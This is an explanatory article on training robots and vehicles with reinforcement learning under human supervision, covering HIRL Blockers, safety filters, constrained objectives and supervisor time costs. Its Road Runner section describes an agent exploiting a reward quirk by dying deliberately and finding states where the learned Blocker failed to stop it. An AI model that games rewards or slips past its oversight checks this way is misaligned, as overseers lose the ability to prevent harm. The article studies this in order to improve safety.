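# Human Supervision of Reinforcement Learning in Robots and Vehicles: Safety During Training and Sample Efficiency

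## What does it mean to train a robot or vehicle safely under human supervision?

A person learning to drive practises on real roads, next to an instructor who can take the wheel. Engineers can train a robot or a self-driving car in much the same way. The learner is a program that improves by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, and the instructor is a supervisor who watches the program and overrides it when something is about to go wrong. The supervisor is usually a person but is sometimes a second program. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) made the same comparison in *Trial without Error*, where they tested whether a human could block every dangerous action while a program learned to play video games.

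A human learner already knows that walls are hard and that pedestrians matter, but a program that starts from scratch has no such knowledge, so the comparison slightly overstates the program's starting point. Most of what follows comes from that difference.

### How the agent learns

The agent is the program that makes the decisions. At each time step it receives a description of its situation, called the state. For a car, the state might include its speed, its heading and the distances to nearby objects. The agent then picks an action, such as a steering angle and an amount of braking. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that is high when the car makes progress and low when it does badly. The policy, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions.

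The agent's goal, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it, is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The value function measures that sum from any given starting state s:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The related quantity Q(s, a) is the expected sum when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy after that. An agent with accurate Q values for the best policy would drive well by picking the action with the highest Q in every state.

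At the start of training the Q values are guesses, so the agent has to explore by trying actions that do not currently look best. Commonly, it takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with some small probability ε. This is harmless in simulation, but for a real car that makes ten decisions a second, an ε of 0.05 means a random steering command every two seconds on average.

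Algorithms also differ in which experience they can learn from. On-policy learning uses only steps that the agent's current policy produced, so it needs new ones after each update. Off-policy learning can also use steps that another controller produced, including an older version of the agent or a human demonstrator. An off-policy agent stores its past steps in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that this reuse reduces the number of interactions the agent needs with the environment. In supervised training, the agent can also learn from the steps recorded while a human held the controls.

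### Why the agent has to try dangerous things

Suppose the car is on a bridge and the agent has never left a road before. Its Q value for a hard left turn is arbitrary, and will change only when the agent receives rewards after taking that action, or a similar action in a similar state. Saunders and colleagues therefore argue that an agent without prior knowledge will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or something like it. Even an enormous penalty for crashing does not help prevent the first crash, because the agent learns of the penalty by crashing.

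*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reduces the difficulty to a problem with two actions, called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing observable beforehand tells them apart. An untried action might be the good one, so the agent can't safely ignore it, but trying it risks permanent low reward. Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can make up for any error later, which is not true of a car that crashes.

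The argument applies only to model-free agents, which learn values or policies directly without modelling how the world responds. An agent with a good predictive model might work out that going over the edge of a bridge is dangerous without doing it, much as chemists avoid swallowing compounds that nobody has ever swallowed (an example from Saunders and colleagues). Human demonstrations can also provide a sensible starting policy, but the copied policy differs from the human's in places, and further trial and error can reintroduce dangerous behaviour. An agent needs some source of information about danger, and a supervisor is one option.

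### Why simulation does not remove the problem

One way to train safely is to let the agent crash in a simulator and then move the finished policy to the real machine. This often works. According to *Physical AI* (2026), walking robots now routinely run on policies trained entirely in simulation, without any tuning on the real robot. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that policies trained in simulation have also beaten human champions at drone racing.

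Training in simulation works much less well when the machine has to touch things. Simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid, simplify friction, and tend to leave out wear and the drop in a battery's voltage under load. *Hybrid Residual Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Book Insertion* (2026) reports that a policy for sliding a book into a shelf succeeded in 98.5% of simulated attempts but only 63.3% of attempts on the real arm. On the real shelf, a light touch could shift or tilt the neighbouring book and narrow the gap, while the simulated slot kept its shape however hard the arm pushed. *Physical AI* reports that this sort of manipulation typically still needs some real data.

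People are harder to simulate than books. Simulators usually represent them as simple agents with preset movements, and a policy can come to depend on those movements. Aljalbout and colleagues warn more generally that a policy can score well by exploiting a simulator's errors, and that moving such a policy to hardware can endanger the robot and anyone near it. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester pointed out in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that some machines have no usable simulator. Simulation can reduce, and sometimes eliminate, the learning that has to happen on the real machine, but the agent still makes mistakes on real hardware during any learning that remains.

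### Safe training and a safe controller

"Safe" can describe the training or the controller it produces, and a method can achieve either one without the other. Suppose a small car is learning to drive on a road beside a ditch. If a supervisor straightens the wheel every time the car drifts, and the agent receives no penalty for drifting, the car never enters the ditch during training. But the agent has no incentive to learn to steer away from the ditch, so the car may drive straight into it without the supervisor. If the same car trains unsupervised, with a large penalty for each fall, it may enter the ditch two hundred times but end up with a policy that keeps well clear of it.

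Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested something similar to human supervision on a simulated drone. The supervisor was a safety filter, a program that checks each proposed action against a model of the drone's motion and replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. They also penalised the agent for needing corrections and began each run from a state that the filter could certify as safe. With all three measures, the drone broke a limit in about 2.2 of every 1,000 training steps, compared with 828 without any of them. This comparison somewhat overstates the filter's benefit, because the drone had to trace a figure-eight that ran slightly outside the permitted area, so an unsupervised agent earned reward by breaking the limits.

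The researchers then tested the controllers without the filter, and all of them broke limits. One controller that had scored 214 out of a possible 250 with the filter scored 31 without it. With a penalty ten times heavier, the score stayed at about 211 with or without the filter, but some violations remained.

The opposite case is common in research on constraints. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) aim for a finished policy with no unsafe events, and assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting where violations do no harm. That assumption is reasonable for a simulated robot but not for a car training on a public road. Which kind of safety a project needs depends partly on whether the supervisor stays on after training. A filter can run for the life of the machine, but a person usually can't supervise for that long, so a policy that has relied on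 a person has to become safe by itself.

### A budget for cost, or a ban

To put safety into mathematics, researchers usually add a second number, cost, that the environment charges for unsafe events such as collisions. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the problem of collecting as much reward as possible while keeping expected cost within a budget d. In the form that *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, for runs of H steps:

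$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t\right] \le d$$

where c_t is the cost at step t. The important symbol is the expectation, because the budget applies to an average over runs. Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, often comes with a budget of 25. A policy that incurs a cost of 25 in every run meets it. So does a policy that incurs 1,000 in one run out of forty and nothing in the others.

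A limit on average cost is sensible for wear or battery use, as Wagner and colleagues say. It is an odd requirement for collisions with people, since it fixes in advance how much catastrophic harm is acceptable. The alternative is a ban, which requires the probability of an unsafe event to be zero at every step. This is equivalent to a CMDP with d = 0, because costs are never negative and so can average zero only if the probability of incurring any cost is zero. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an intermediate requirement: the machine must stay inside a safe set of states for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ.

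Each of these formulas is a condition on a policy, not on the training process. An algorithm may pass through thousands of policies that break the condition before reaching one that meets it. Training is safe only if every policy the agent runs along the way meets the condition, or if something outside the agent intercepts unsafe actions.

### Dangers that a last-second override cannot avert

Whether an outside override can prevent a catastrophe depends on when the danger began. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if changing course just beforehand would avert it. In the video game Pong, they declared a strip at the bottom of the screen forbidden. Entering the strip is locally avoidable because the paddle can always move up. Losing a point often is not, because the decisive error happened hundreds of frames earlier and the paddle is now too far away to reach the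 ball in time.

A good supervisor keeps the machine out of failures and also out of earlier situations in which failure may be inescapable. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall with no room to swerve, it will crash even though it has not hit anything yet. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, distinguish these "no-win" situations from failure states, such as the collision itself.

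The boundary is even further back for a human supervisor. If the supervisor needs one second to notice and react, the car covers another 20 metres, so the override has to begin 60 metres from the wall. Supervising fast machines is demanding because a supervisor who only recognises trouble when it is close can prevent only the locally avoidable dangers. The supervisor has to foresee the others, which takes skill at the task and sometimes means overriding an action that looks harmless.

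### What a supervisor can do

A supervisor has four main ways to act on the training, and three of them work while the machine is moving.

| What the supervisor does | Protection at that moment | What the agent can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the episode (the current run) | Yes, if stopping is itself safe | The steps that led up to the stop |
| Blocks an action and sends a safe one instead | Yes, against locally avoidable dangers | Which action was unacceptable |
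| Takes over the controls for a stretch | Yes, and against slower dangers if the supervisor starts early | What to do instead |
| Labels recorded behaviour afterwards | None | Which behaviour people prefer |

Stopping protects the simulated wheeled robot that Oh and colleagues used, which is safe once it stands still, but not a drone in mid-air or a car in the fast lane. Labelling a crash can make later runs safer, but it can't prevent that crash.

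Blocking and taking over are both interventions, and at the level of a single step they look alike. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, who trained a driving policy on a real ground vehicle, write the action that reaches the vehicle as

$$a_b = I(s,a)\,a_h + \big(1 - I(s,a)\big)\,a_n$$

where a_n is the agent's action, a_h is the human's, and I is 1 when the human intervenes and 0 otherwise. A takeover keeps I at 1 for a stretch of time, so that it also leaves behind a demonstration. Li and colleagues store those steps in a separate human buffer.

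If the agent proposes a left turn but the supervisor makes the car go right, the buffer could pair the outcome with either action. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that an on-policy algorithm has to store the agent's proposal, as if the override were part of the environment. An off-policy algorithm may store the safe action instead and treat the supervisor as an expert to learn from. This is one reason methods built around takeovers tend to be off-policy.

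*UniIntervene++* (2026) divides the supervisor's work into monitoring the robot, deciding when to step in, and producing the correction. Most systems leave all three jobs to one person, but they can be separated. In Plaut and colleagues' scheme, the agent monitors itself and asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, so the protection depends on how well the agent recognizes those situations.

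### Training violations, environment steps and human time

Training violations are unsafe events or breaches of a cost limit that happen during training. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend counting them separately for each constraint, since a single total can hide one serious collision among many trivial breaches. A shorter run also gives the agent fewer chances to crash, so it matters whether a method lowers violations per step or only needs fewer steps.

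Environment steps measure how much experience the agent used, and they are the basis of sample efficiency: the fewer steps an agent needs to reach a given performance, the more sample-efficient it is. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write the measure as

$$J^{\text{eff}} = \min |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad R(\text{Train}(D)) > R_{\min}$$

which is the size of the smallest dataset D that trains a policy with a return R above the threshold R_min. The threshold matters a good deal, because a method that is quick to become mediocre may be slow to become good. Steps in which the human drove count too, since the machine was running and wearing out all the same.

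Human time is the hardest of the three to measure, because the easiest number to record underestimates it. Software can log the intervention rate, which is the share of training steps in which the supervisor is in control, and the human data, which are the steps for which a person supplied the action. But a supervisor who drives for 5% of the steps may have watched all of them. Saunders and colleagues therefore calculate human time as the time a person needs per observation multiplied by the number of observations, and they estimate that each observation takes at least about a tenth of a second. At that pace, a million observations take nearly 28 hours of unbroken attention. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, also say that fatigue, slow reactions and expense limit how long supervised training can last, so an hour of watching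 late in a session may add less safety than an hour at the start.

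## Can a human block every dangerous action while an agent learns?

An agent that learns a video game from the screen may need 100 million observations, which is too many for a person to watch. A human supervisor who wants every dangerous action blocked must therefore hand over the job at some point. Saunders and colleagues proposed Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL), in which a person blocks actions for a few hours and a second program learns to imitate the person's decisions, then takes over the blocking. Much of the later work on supervised training builds on HIRL.

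### How HIRL works

HIRL relies on the supervisor's judgment to identify catastrophic actions, not on a mathematical definition of danger. An action is catastrophic if the supervisor would never accept it, even from a complete beginner. Hitting a pedestrian qualifies, but the supervisor allows driving that is merely bad, such as going too slowly.

At each time step, the supervisor sees the state s and the agent's proposed action a. The supervisor passes acceptable actions to the environment. If the action would be catastrophic, the supervisor replaces it with a safe action a* and replaces the reward with a penalty r*. The agent learns from the penalty that its proposal was bad, without the catastrophe occurring.

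Meanwhile, software records every state-action pair (s, a) and labels it by whether the person blocked it. A classifier called the Blocker trains on these labels to predict the person's decisions. The person supervises until the Blocker does well on labelled examples held out from training, and then leaves. The Blocker stays in place permanently because the agent may keep trying random actions long after it has become skilled.

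Saunders and colleagues tuned the Blocker to err on the side of blocking, because missing a catastrophic action causes an accident, while stopping a safe one only slightly limits the agent's freedom. The Blocker gives each action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks everything above a threshold. Saunders and colleagues suggest setting the threshold very low at first, so that the Blocker stops many harmless actions too, and raising it until the agent has enough freedom to learn the task.

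The Blocker must also replace each action it blocks. In principle, it could learn replacements from the person's own substitutions, but the experiments used simpler rules. In Pong, the replacement was always "up". In Space Invaders, it was the agent's own action without the shot. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again until it picked an action the Blocker allowed. These rules suit games with a handful of buttons. Similar rules would be harder to write for a steering wheel, because the possible replacements are continuous and the right one depends on the traffic.

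### Three games and 4.5 hours of watching

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to treat as catastrophic. In Pong, it was the paddle entering the forbidden strip. In Space Invaders, it was the player shooting the barriers that protect it. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player's bird along a road, it was the bird dying on the first level. All three are locally avoidable, so the supervisor did not need to play the games well.

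Two of the researchers supervised the agent themselves. A new agent played for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so that a person could judge every frame. They then paused the game, trained the Blocker, and let the agent play at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours with only the Blocker supervising. The need to slow the game limits how far the result applies outside Atari, because a supervisor who takes 0.8 seconds over each observation, as in Pong, would be too slow to check every steering command of a car on a public road.

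Without supervision, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, either during the human's shift or afterwards, and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, HIRL cut the death rate fiftyfold, from 5 per 1,000 frames to 0.1. At the same rate per decision, a car making ten decisions a second would still crash about every 17 minutes.

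Saunders and colleagues saw no sign that blocking slowed learning, even though an agent faces a more confusing game when some of its actions are replaced with others. The blocked agents seemed to improve faster than agents that received the same penalties without being blocked, and they ended with much better scores.

The Pong Blocker also worked on agents that were not used to train it. The researchers attached it to agents with other network designs, to one with a different learning algorithm, and to one that they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden strip. It blocked every attempt to enter the strip. When a Blocker transfers like this, the supervisor's hours of work can serve many training runs. But a paddle that is too low is about as simple as a danger can be, and the results in Road Runner were quite different.

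### Why the penalised agent kept crashing

Agents that receive a large penalty for each catastrophic action may still need a Blocker after the early stage of training. The researchers tested this with a second set of agents, whose catastrophic actions a person blocked at first, as in HIRL. After that, the agents received the penalty but nothing stopped them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best total score an agent could reach, so no reward could outweigh a catastrophe. The comparison was weaker in Space Invaders because the software capped all rewards and penalties at 1. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but the rate levelled off above zero in all three games.

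There are two plausible reasons for this in Pong. The agent chose its actions at random according to the probabilities in its policy, so it might occasionally have drawn an unlikely one. Or continued training might have made it forget what it had learned about the strip. To test these explanations, Saunders and colleagues made the HIRL agent always take its most probable action, set its learning rate to zero so that its network stopped changing, or did both. The table gives the number of catastrophes per episode that the agent attempted and the Blocker had to stop.

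| How the agent picks actions | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

While the agent was still learning, the rate of attempted catastrophic actions was higher without randomness in its choices than with it. Switching off learning cut the rate by three quarters when the randomness remained and to zero when it was removed. So most of the attempts came from forgetting, and a small remainder came from chance. After the agent had mastered the game, the probability that its policy gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. It is therefore risky to assume that freezing an agent makes it safe, because a network frozen at a bad moment would presumably keep the 0.3 probability.

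Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, had already described how an agent can forget a danger. A program that kept a separate table entry for every state would never forget one, but a neural network shares its parameters among all states, and each update adjusts them to fit the experience it is training on. Once the agent has learned to avoid a cliff, cliffs become rare in that experience and eventually disappear from it. Training then no longer keeps their estimated values low, and the policy can drift back towards the edge until the agent falls and learns to avoid the cliff again.

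In the simplest demonstration, an agent climbs a hill. Its position is a number between 0 and 1, each step moves it left or right by about 0.01, and it earns more reward the higher it is. If it goes past the top, it falls off and the episode ends, so it should climb and then step back whenever it gets close to the edge. A standard deep Q-learning agent quickly found a good policy, but with further training it lost that policy and always moved right.

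Lipton and colleagues' remedy was a "fear model", a separate classifier that estimates whether a catastrophe lies within the next few steps. It keeps a separate store of the states that led up to past catastrophes, so they never get crowded out, and its output lowers the value the agent learns for dangerous states. On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In the submarine game Seaquest, agents with a fear model scored much higher but lost lives about as often as before. Like a penalty, a fear model cannot prevent the first crash.

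A simpler idea is to train the agent on old crashes more often. Lipton and colleagues tried this and found no improvement. In *Look Before You Leap*, by contrast, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) stored safe and unsafe steps separately, sampled equally from both, and credit this for part of the fall in catastrophes among their simulated robots. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sampling, because the agents with the divided store also had a Blocker and the others did not. The Blocker's advantage in HIRL is that the agent's forgetting cannot affect it. It has finished training and keeps intercepting dangerous actions however often the agent tries them again.

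### How the Road Runner Blocker failed

A permanent Blocker has its own weakness, because it learns from data collected while the agent still plays badly. During the hours of human supervision, the agent reaches only the situations that bad play leads to. Millions of frames later, it reaches different situations, and the Blocker has to judge them without any similar labelled examples.

Road Runner made the problem worse because an agent can score more by dying at the right moment. It then repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. Learning agents often discover this strategy and keep using it. The first Blocker prevented the usual version, and deaths were rare for a long time. After about 16 million frames, however, the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The agent had found another way to die, in a part of the screen that looked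 unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the Blocker failed to stop it.

Random exploration will sooner or later hit on an action that the Blocker wrongly allows. The result is one accident if the action earns no reward. If it earns a reward, the agent learns to repeat it, which makes further accidents close to inevitable even when the Blocker rarely makes mistakes. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

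To repair the Blocker, the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in its 20,000 training frames, then retrained it. The death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which suggests that the quality of a supervisor's decisions can matter as much as their number. This also means that the Blocker learns and retains the errors a supervisor makes during occasional lapses, which are hard to avoid over 4.5 hours of watching.

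Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further shifts when the agent starts to reach new situations. This would supply the missing examples, but it requires a reliable way to detect new situations. If the detector misses an unfamiliar danger, the agent is as exposed as it would be if the Blocker had missed it.

### The cost of the supervisor's time

The length of the supervisor's shift depends on how many examples the Blocker needs. To estimate it, Saunders and colleagues split the number of observations in their formula for human time into two factors:

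$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here C is the total time, t_human is the time per observation, N_cat is the number of attempted catastrophes needed to train the Blocker, and ρ is the number of observations the supervisor reviews per attempted catastrophe.

In Pong, the supervisor took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 of them:

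$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900 \text{ seconds} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

This was affordable only because the agent was so bad at avoiding the strip. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and ρ rose to around 100,000. Suppose the researchers had started with an agent that already behaved this well, perhaps because it had trained on a similar game. To collect the same 120 examples they would have needed

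$$0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9{,}600{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 110 \text{ days}$$

of watching without a break, or about 333 eight-hour shifts, to teach a program that a paddle should not go too low.

An agent that learns faster can therefore take more of its supervisor's time. Once a few blocks have taught it to avoid the penalty, it rarely gives the Blocker new examples of what to block, and the supervisor has to watch thousands of harmless frames to catch the next one. The supervisor cannot stop watching when the agent behaves well, because the agent may forget what it learned.

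A similar problem occurred in Space Invaders, where the agent starts on the left of the screen. When the supervisor blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it learned to stay in the corner beyond that barrier, where it received no penalties. For many episodes it never went near the other two barriers. The researchers estimated that collecting a full set of examples would have taken 70 hours. They avoided this by starting some episodes in the middle or on the right.

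Xu and colleagues dealt with it more directly. While the person was labelling, they hid the penalties for catastrophes from the agent, so it kept hitting obstacles, and they started some episodes close to an obstacle. At about 0.1 seconds per label, the labelling took roughly 3 hours for a sliding puck and a two-jointed arm, and 5 hours for a four-legged walker. This works well in a simulator, but on a real machine it deliberately keeps the agent dangerous for longer, and the person has to stop more real accidents.

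A more sample-efficient agent does not always need more human supervision, because the amount depends on whether the dangers are near the starting point or far away. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms, an agent can die by walking off ledges, and the algorithms of 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimate that supervising this would take a year or more, and at the Pong supervisor's pace it would take about two and a half years. An agent that explored faster would reach the ledges sooner and save most of that time. The agent that needed the least supervision would find every kind of danger quickly but learn from it slowly. Saunders and colleagues suggest agents that seek out catastrophes early, while the person is still there to block them.

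### Shortening the shift with a predictive model

They also suggested giving the agent a predictive model. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) built a version of this in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*. Their system first explores at random for 50 episodes and trains a network to predict the next state and reward. For another 150 episodes, it uses that network to simulate many random sequences of actions, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out the first action and plans again. An ordinary model-free agent then gets its starting policy from the successful runs and trains for 1,000 more episodes. A person blocks unsafe actions for only the first 25 episodes, up to 1,000 steps, and a Blocker does so afterwards. At the Pong supervisor's pace, 1,000 steps would take about 13 minutes.

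The tests used two small grid worlds, one with a fire to avoid and one on an island surrounded by water. In the fire world, a plain model-free agent entered the fire 162 times during training. A Blocker alone reduced this to 54, the predictive model alone to 49, and the two together to 7. On the island, the corresponding numbers were 188, 157, 100 and 22. There, the Blocker helped the model-free agent only a little. It helped the agent with the predictive model much more, as that agent started from a sensible policy and attempted dangerous actions less often.

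Prakash and colleagues also compared Blockers trained on different amounts of supervision on the island. The Blocker agreed with the person 89% of the time after training on 1,000 labelled steps from the planning agent, and 86% of the time after training on 2,000 from a model-free agent. The planning agent's steps thus gave slightly higher agreement with half as many labels, which the researchers attribute to the wider range of situations that agent visited. This is the paper's best evidence of a saving in human time.

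The island Blocker caught 100% of the dangerous actions in test examples set aside from its training data, but it missed some when the agent later trained under it, which led to the 22 remaining catastrophes. The test examples evidently did not cover everything the agent would later do, so a supervisor who relied on that test to decide when to leave would have left too early. The fire world has only 16 squares and four possible moves, so 1,000 labels could cover every combination about 15 times, which would not be possible for a real robot.

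Prediction can also help with dangers that begin well before the accident. Before each action, Xu and colleagues' system predicted up to ten steps of the current policy's behaviour and checked them with a group of four Blockers. If the Blockers detected a likely catastrophe, a planner took over and searched for a safer action. One test used a puck that had to stay out of a forbidden area. An agile version could stop within a single step, while a sluggish version needed about a dozen steps from full speed. A HIRL-style Blocker that checked only the next action protected the agile puck but failed with the sluggish one. With look-ahead, catastrophes were close to zero for both. Somebody still has to know the task well enough to choose a long enough look-ahead, and the learned model has to be accurate near the danger.

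### Asking before acting

HIRL's supervisor watches every frame to catch the few that matter. In *Parenting* (2019), Frye and Feige tried to have the agent ask for help only where it needs it, and combined this with feedback on recorded behaviour. Before each step, their agent counts how many times, f, it has already asked for guidance in immediate surroundings like its current ones. It then asks again with probability p^f. In a new place f is zero, so it always asks. With p at 0.5, it asks half the time after one question and a quarter of the time after two. With p at 0.99, it still asks about 90% of the time after ten.

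When the agent asks for guidance, it proposes two actions, and the human supervisor, or "parent", picks one, accepts either, or rejects both and makes it propose again. In familiar places, the agent acts alone and records short clips, which it later shows to the parent in pairs for comparison. The policy is trained directly to predict which action the parent would prefer. Because it isn't trained to maximize a reward, training doesn't encourage the agent to retry rejected actions to test whether they earn one.

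Frye and Feige trained agents from scratch on an island surrounded by water, 1,000 times with each method. The averages per training run were:

| Method | Deaths | Questions before acting | Clip comparisons afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | 0 | 0 |
| Clip comparisons only | 47 | 0 | 51 |
| Guidance, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Guidance, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

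The timing of the supervisor's answers mattered far more for safety during training than their number. The second and fourth methods both required about 50 answers, but the agent died 47 times when the answers came after the event and usually not at all when they came before it.

The "parent" in these experiments was a program that knew the exact value of every action and never made a mistake. A person would be slower and less consistent, and Frye and Feige say that tests with real people are still needed. The measure of familiarity also relied on the grid, where the agent could match the four neighbouring squares exactly to ones it had seen before, whereas a camera on a moving car never records the same image twice.

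An agent that learns only from a parent's preferences could also end up no better than the parent. To avoid this, the agent shows progressively longer clips, so that the parent can see when an odd-looking first move leads to a better result a few steps later. In a plant-watering task, the parent's own routine watered about two plants per episode, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent watered more than five. The *Parenting* agent came close to the ordinary agent's result with clips of up to four steps. It needed 1,000 questions at each clip length, so teaching it to surpass the parent took far more labour than teaching it to stay out of the water.

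### What came after the Blocker

Researchers have since moved away from training a classifier on a person's yes-or-no decisions. A block shows only that one action was wrong, and on a road or in a workshop there may be hundreds of other wrong ones. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) let the supervisor take the wheel, so that each intervention also demonstrates what to do. If engineers can write an exact model of the environment, software can work out the unsafe actions in advance, without human labels. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for grid worlds. It reports that an agent without such a shield reached a reasonable score but kept breaking the safety rules throughout training, much as the penalised agents did in Atari.

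*UniIntervene++* also hands supervision to a program, but this program keeps learning alongside the robot's policy and supplies its own corrections, and a person steps in only in emergencies. This avoids relying on a judge that learned only from a beginner's mistakes. The person may not be able to leave completely, however. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that in general an agent must either keep consulting its mentor at a steady rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They also proved that the agent can ask less and less often if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones.

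## How safe do explicit constraints keep an agent while it is still learning?

If an engineer can write down what counts as dangerous, software can take over part of the supervisor's work from the first step of training. Engineers do this with a constrained objective or an action filter. A constrained objective penalises the agent for danger, so that training gradually makes the policy safer. An action filter replaces dangerous actions before they reach the machine, without changing the objective. Constrained objectives need less advance knowledge than action filters, so they are easy to apply to a new robot, but the agent usually has to do something unsafe before they have any effect.

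### Putting a price on danger

The Lagrangian method turns the cost budget of a CMDP into a price. The agent maximises its reward minus a weight λ times the amount by which its cost exceeds the budget d:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

Here J_r and J_c are the expected total reward and cost of a run. After each batch of experience, the algorithm measures the average cost and adjusts the weight with a step size η:

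$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{measured cost} - d)\big)$$

Suppose the budget is 25, the measured cost is 40 and the step size is 0.05. The weight rises by 0.05 × 15 = 0.75. If it started at zero, each unit of cost now cancels 0.75 units of reward, which may not be enough to change the agent's behaviour. A robot that gains 2 units of reward from a shortcut through a hazard, at a cost of 1, still has a net gain of 1.25. The shortcut remains worthwhile until the weight passes 2, which at this rate takes three batches, all of them over budget.

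The cost might then fall to 20. The weight then drops by 0.25 per batch, and after two batches the agent again gains by taking the shortcut. The cost therefore tends to swing above and below the budget, and the weight rises only after a breach.

The PID Lagrangian method, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms, reduces these swings. It sets the weight to

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,e + K_I\,I + K_D\,\Delta\big)$$

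where e is the measured cost minus the budget, I is the running sum of e (never below zero), and Δ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The ordinary method uses only the running sum. The proportional term stops adding to the weight as soon as a breach ends, so the weight comes down faster. The derivative term can even raise the weight before a breach. If the cost climbs from 5 to 20 under a budget of 25, with a running sum of zero and all three gains at 0.05, the weight becomes 0.05 × (−5) + 0.05 × 15 = 0.5 while the agent is still within budget.

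A better weight doesn't help with dangers the agent has never encountered. The cost signal is usually 1 when something dangerous happens and 0 otherwise. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the agent therefore needs many dangerous experiences to estimate where the cost comes from. Once it behaves safely, it can forget the danger, as Lipton and colleagues' hill climber did. When Ma and colleagues ran standard constrained methods with a budget of zero, the methods kept exceeding it even after training had settled.

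Their remedy is a signal that rises before the accident. For collisions, they use a "safety index"

$$\phi = \sigma + D_{\min}^{\,n} - D^{\,n} - k\,\dot D$$

where D is the distance to the obstacle, D_min is the smallest safe distance, Ḋ is the rate at which the distance changes, and σ, n and k are constants to tune. A positive index means danger. Take the car from earlier, 30 metres from a wall at 20 metres per second, and for simplicity set σ to 0, n to 1, k to 2 seconds and D_min to 5 metres. The index is 5 − 30 + 40 = 15, so the agent is in trouble although it has hit nothing. At 10 metres per second the index is −5.

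The agent learns how each action changes the index and must bring the index down whenever it is positive. The finished policies had no violations in any test, including one that connected a real vehicle controller to a simulated road. This result does not cover training, when the agent still has to learn the effects of its actions by trying them. Somebody also has to design the index, and the car has to measure the distance and closing speed.

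### Checking each update before making it

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which dates from 2017, can refuse a change to the policy before the agent has tried it. At each update it solves

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_\pi \hat J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat J_c(\pi) \le d, \quad D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

The hats mark predictions based on data from the current policy π_k. The last condition limits how much the new policy's choice of actions can differ from the current policy's, because the predictions are reliable only for similar policies. The policies within this limit form the trust region. If none of them meets the budget, CPO updates the policy only to lower cost.

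An agent that starts within budget can in principle stay there, but the predictions contain errors, and a new agent that behaves randomly may start far above the budget. Researchers who test human takeovers in driving simulators often compare them with CPO and the Lagrangian methods.

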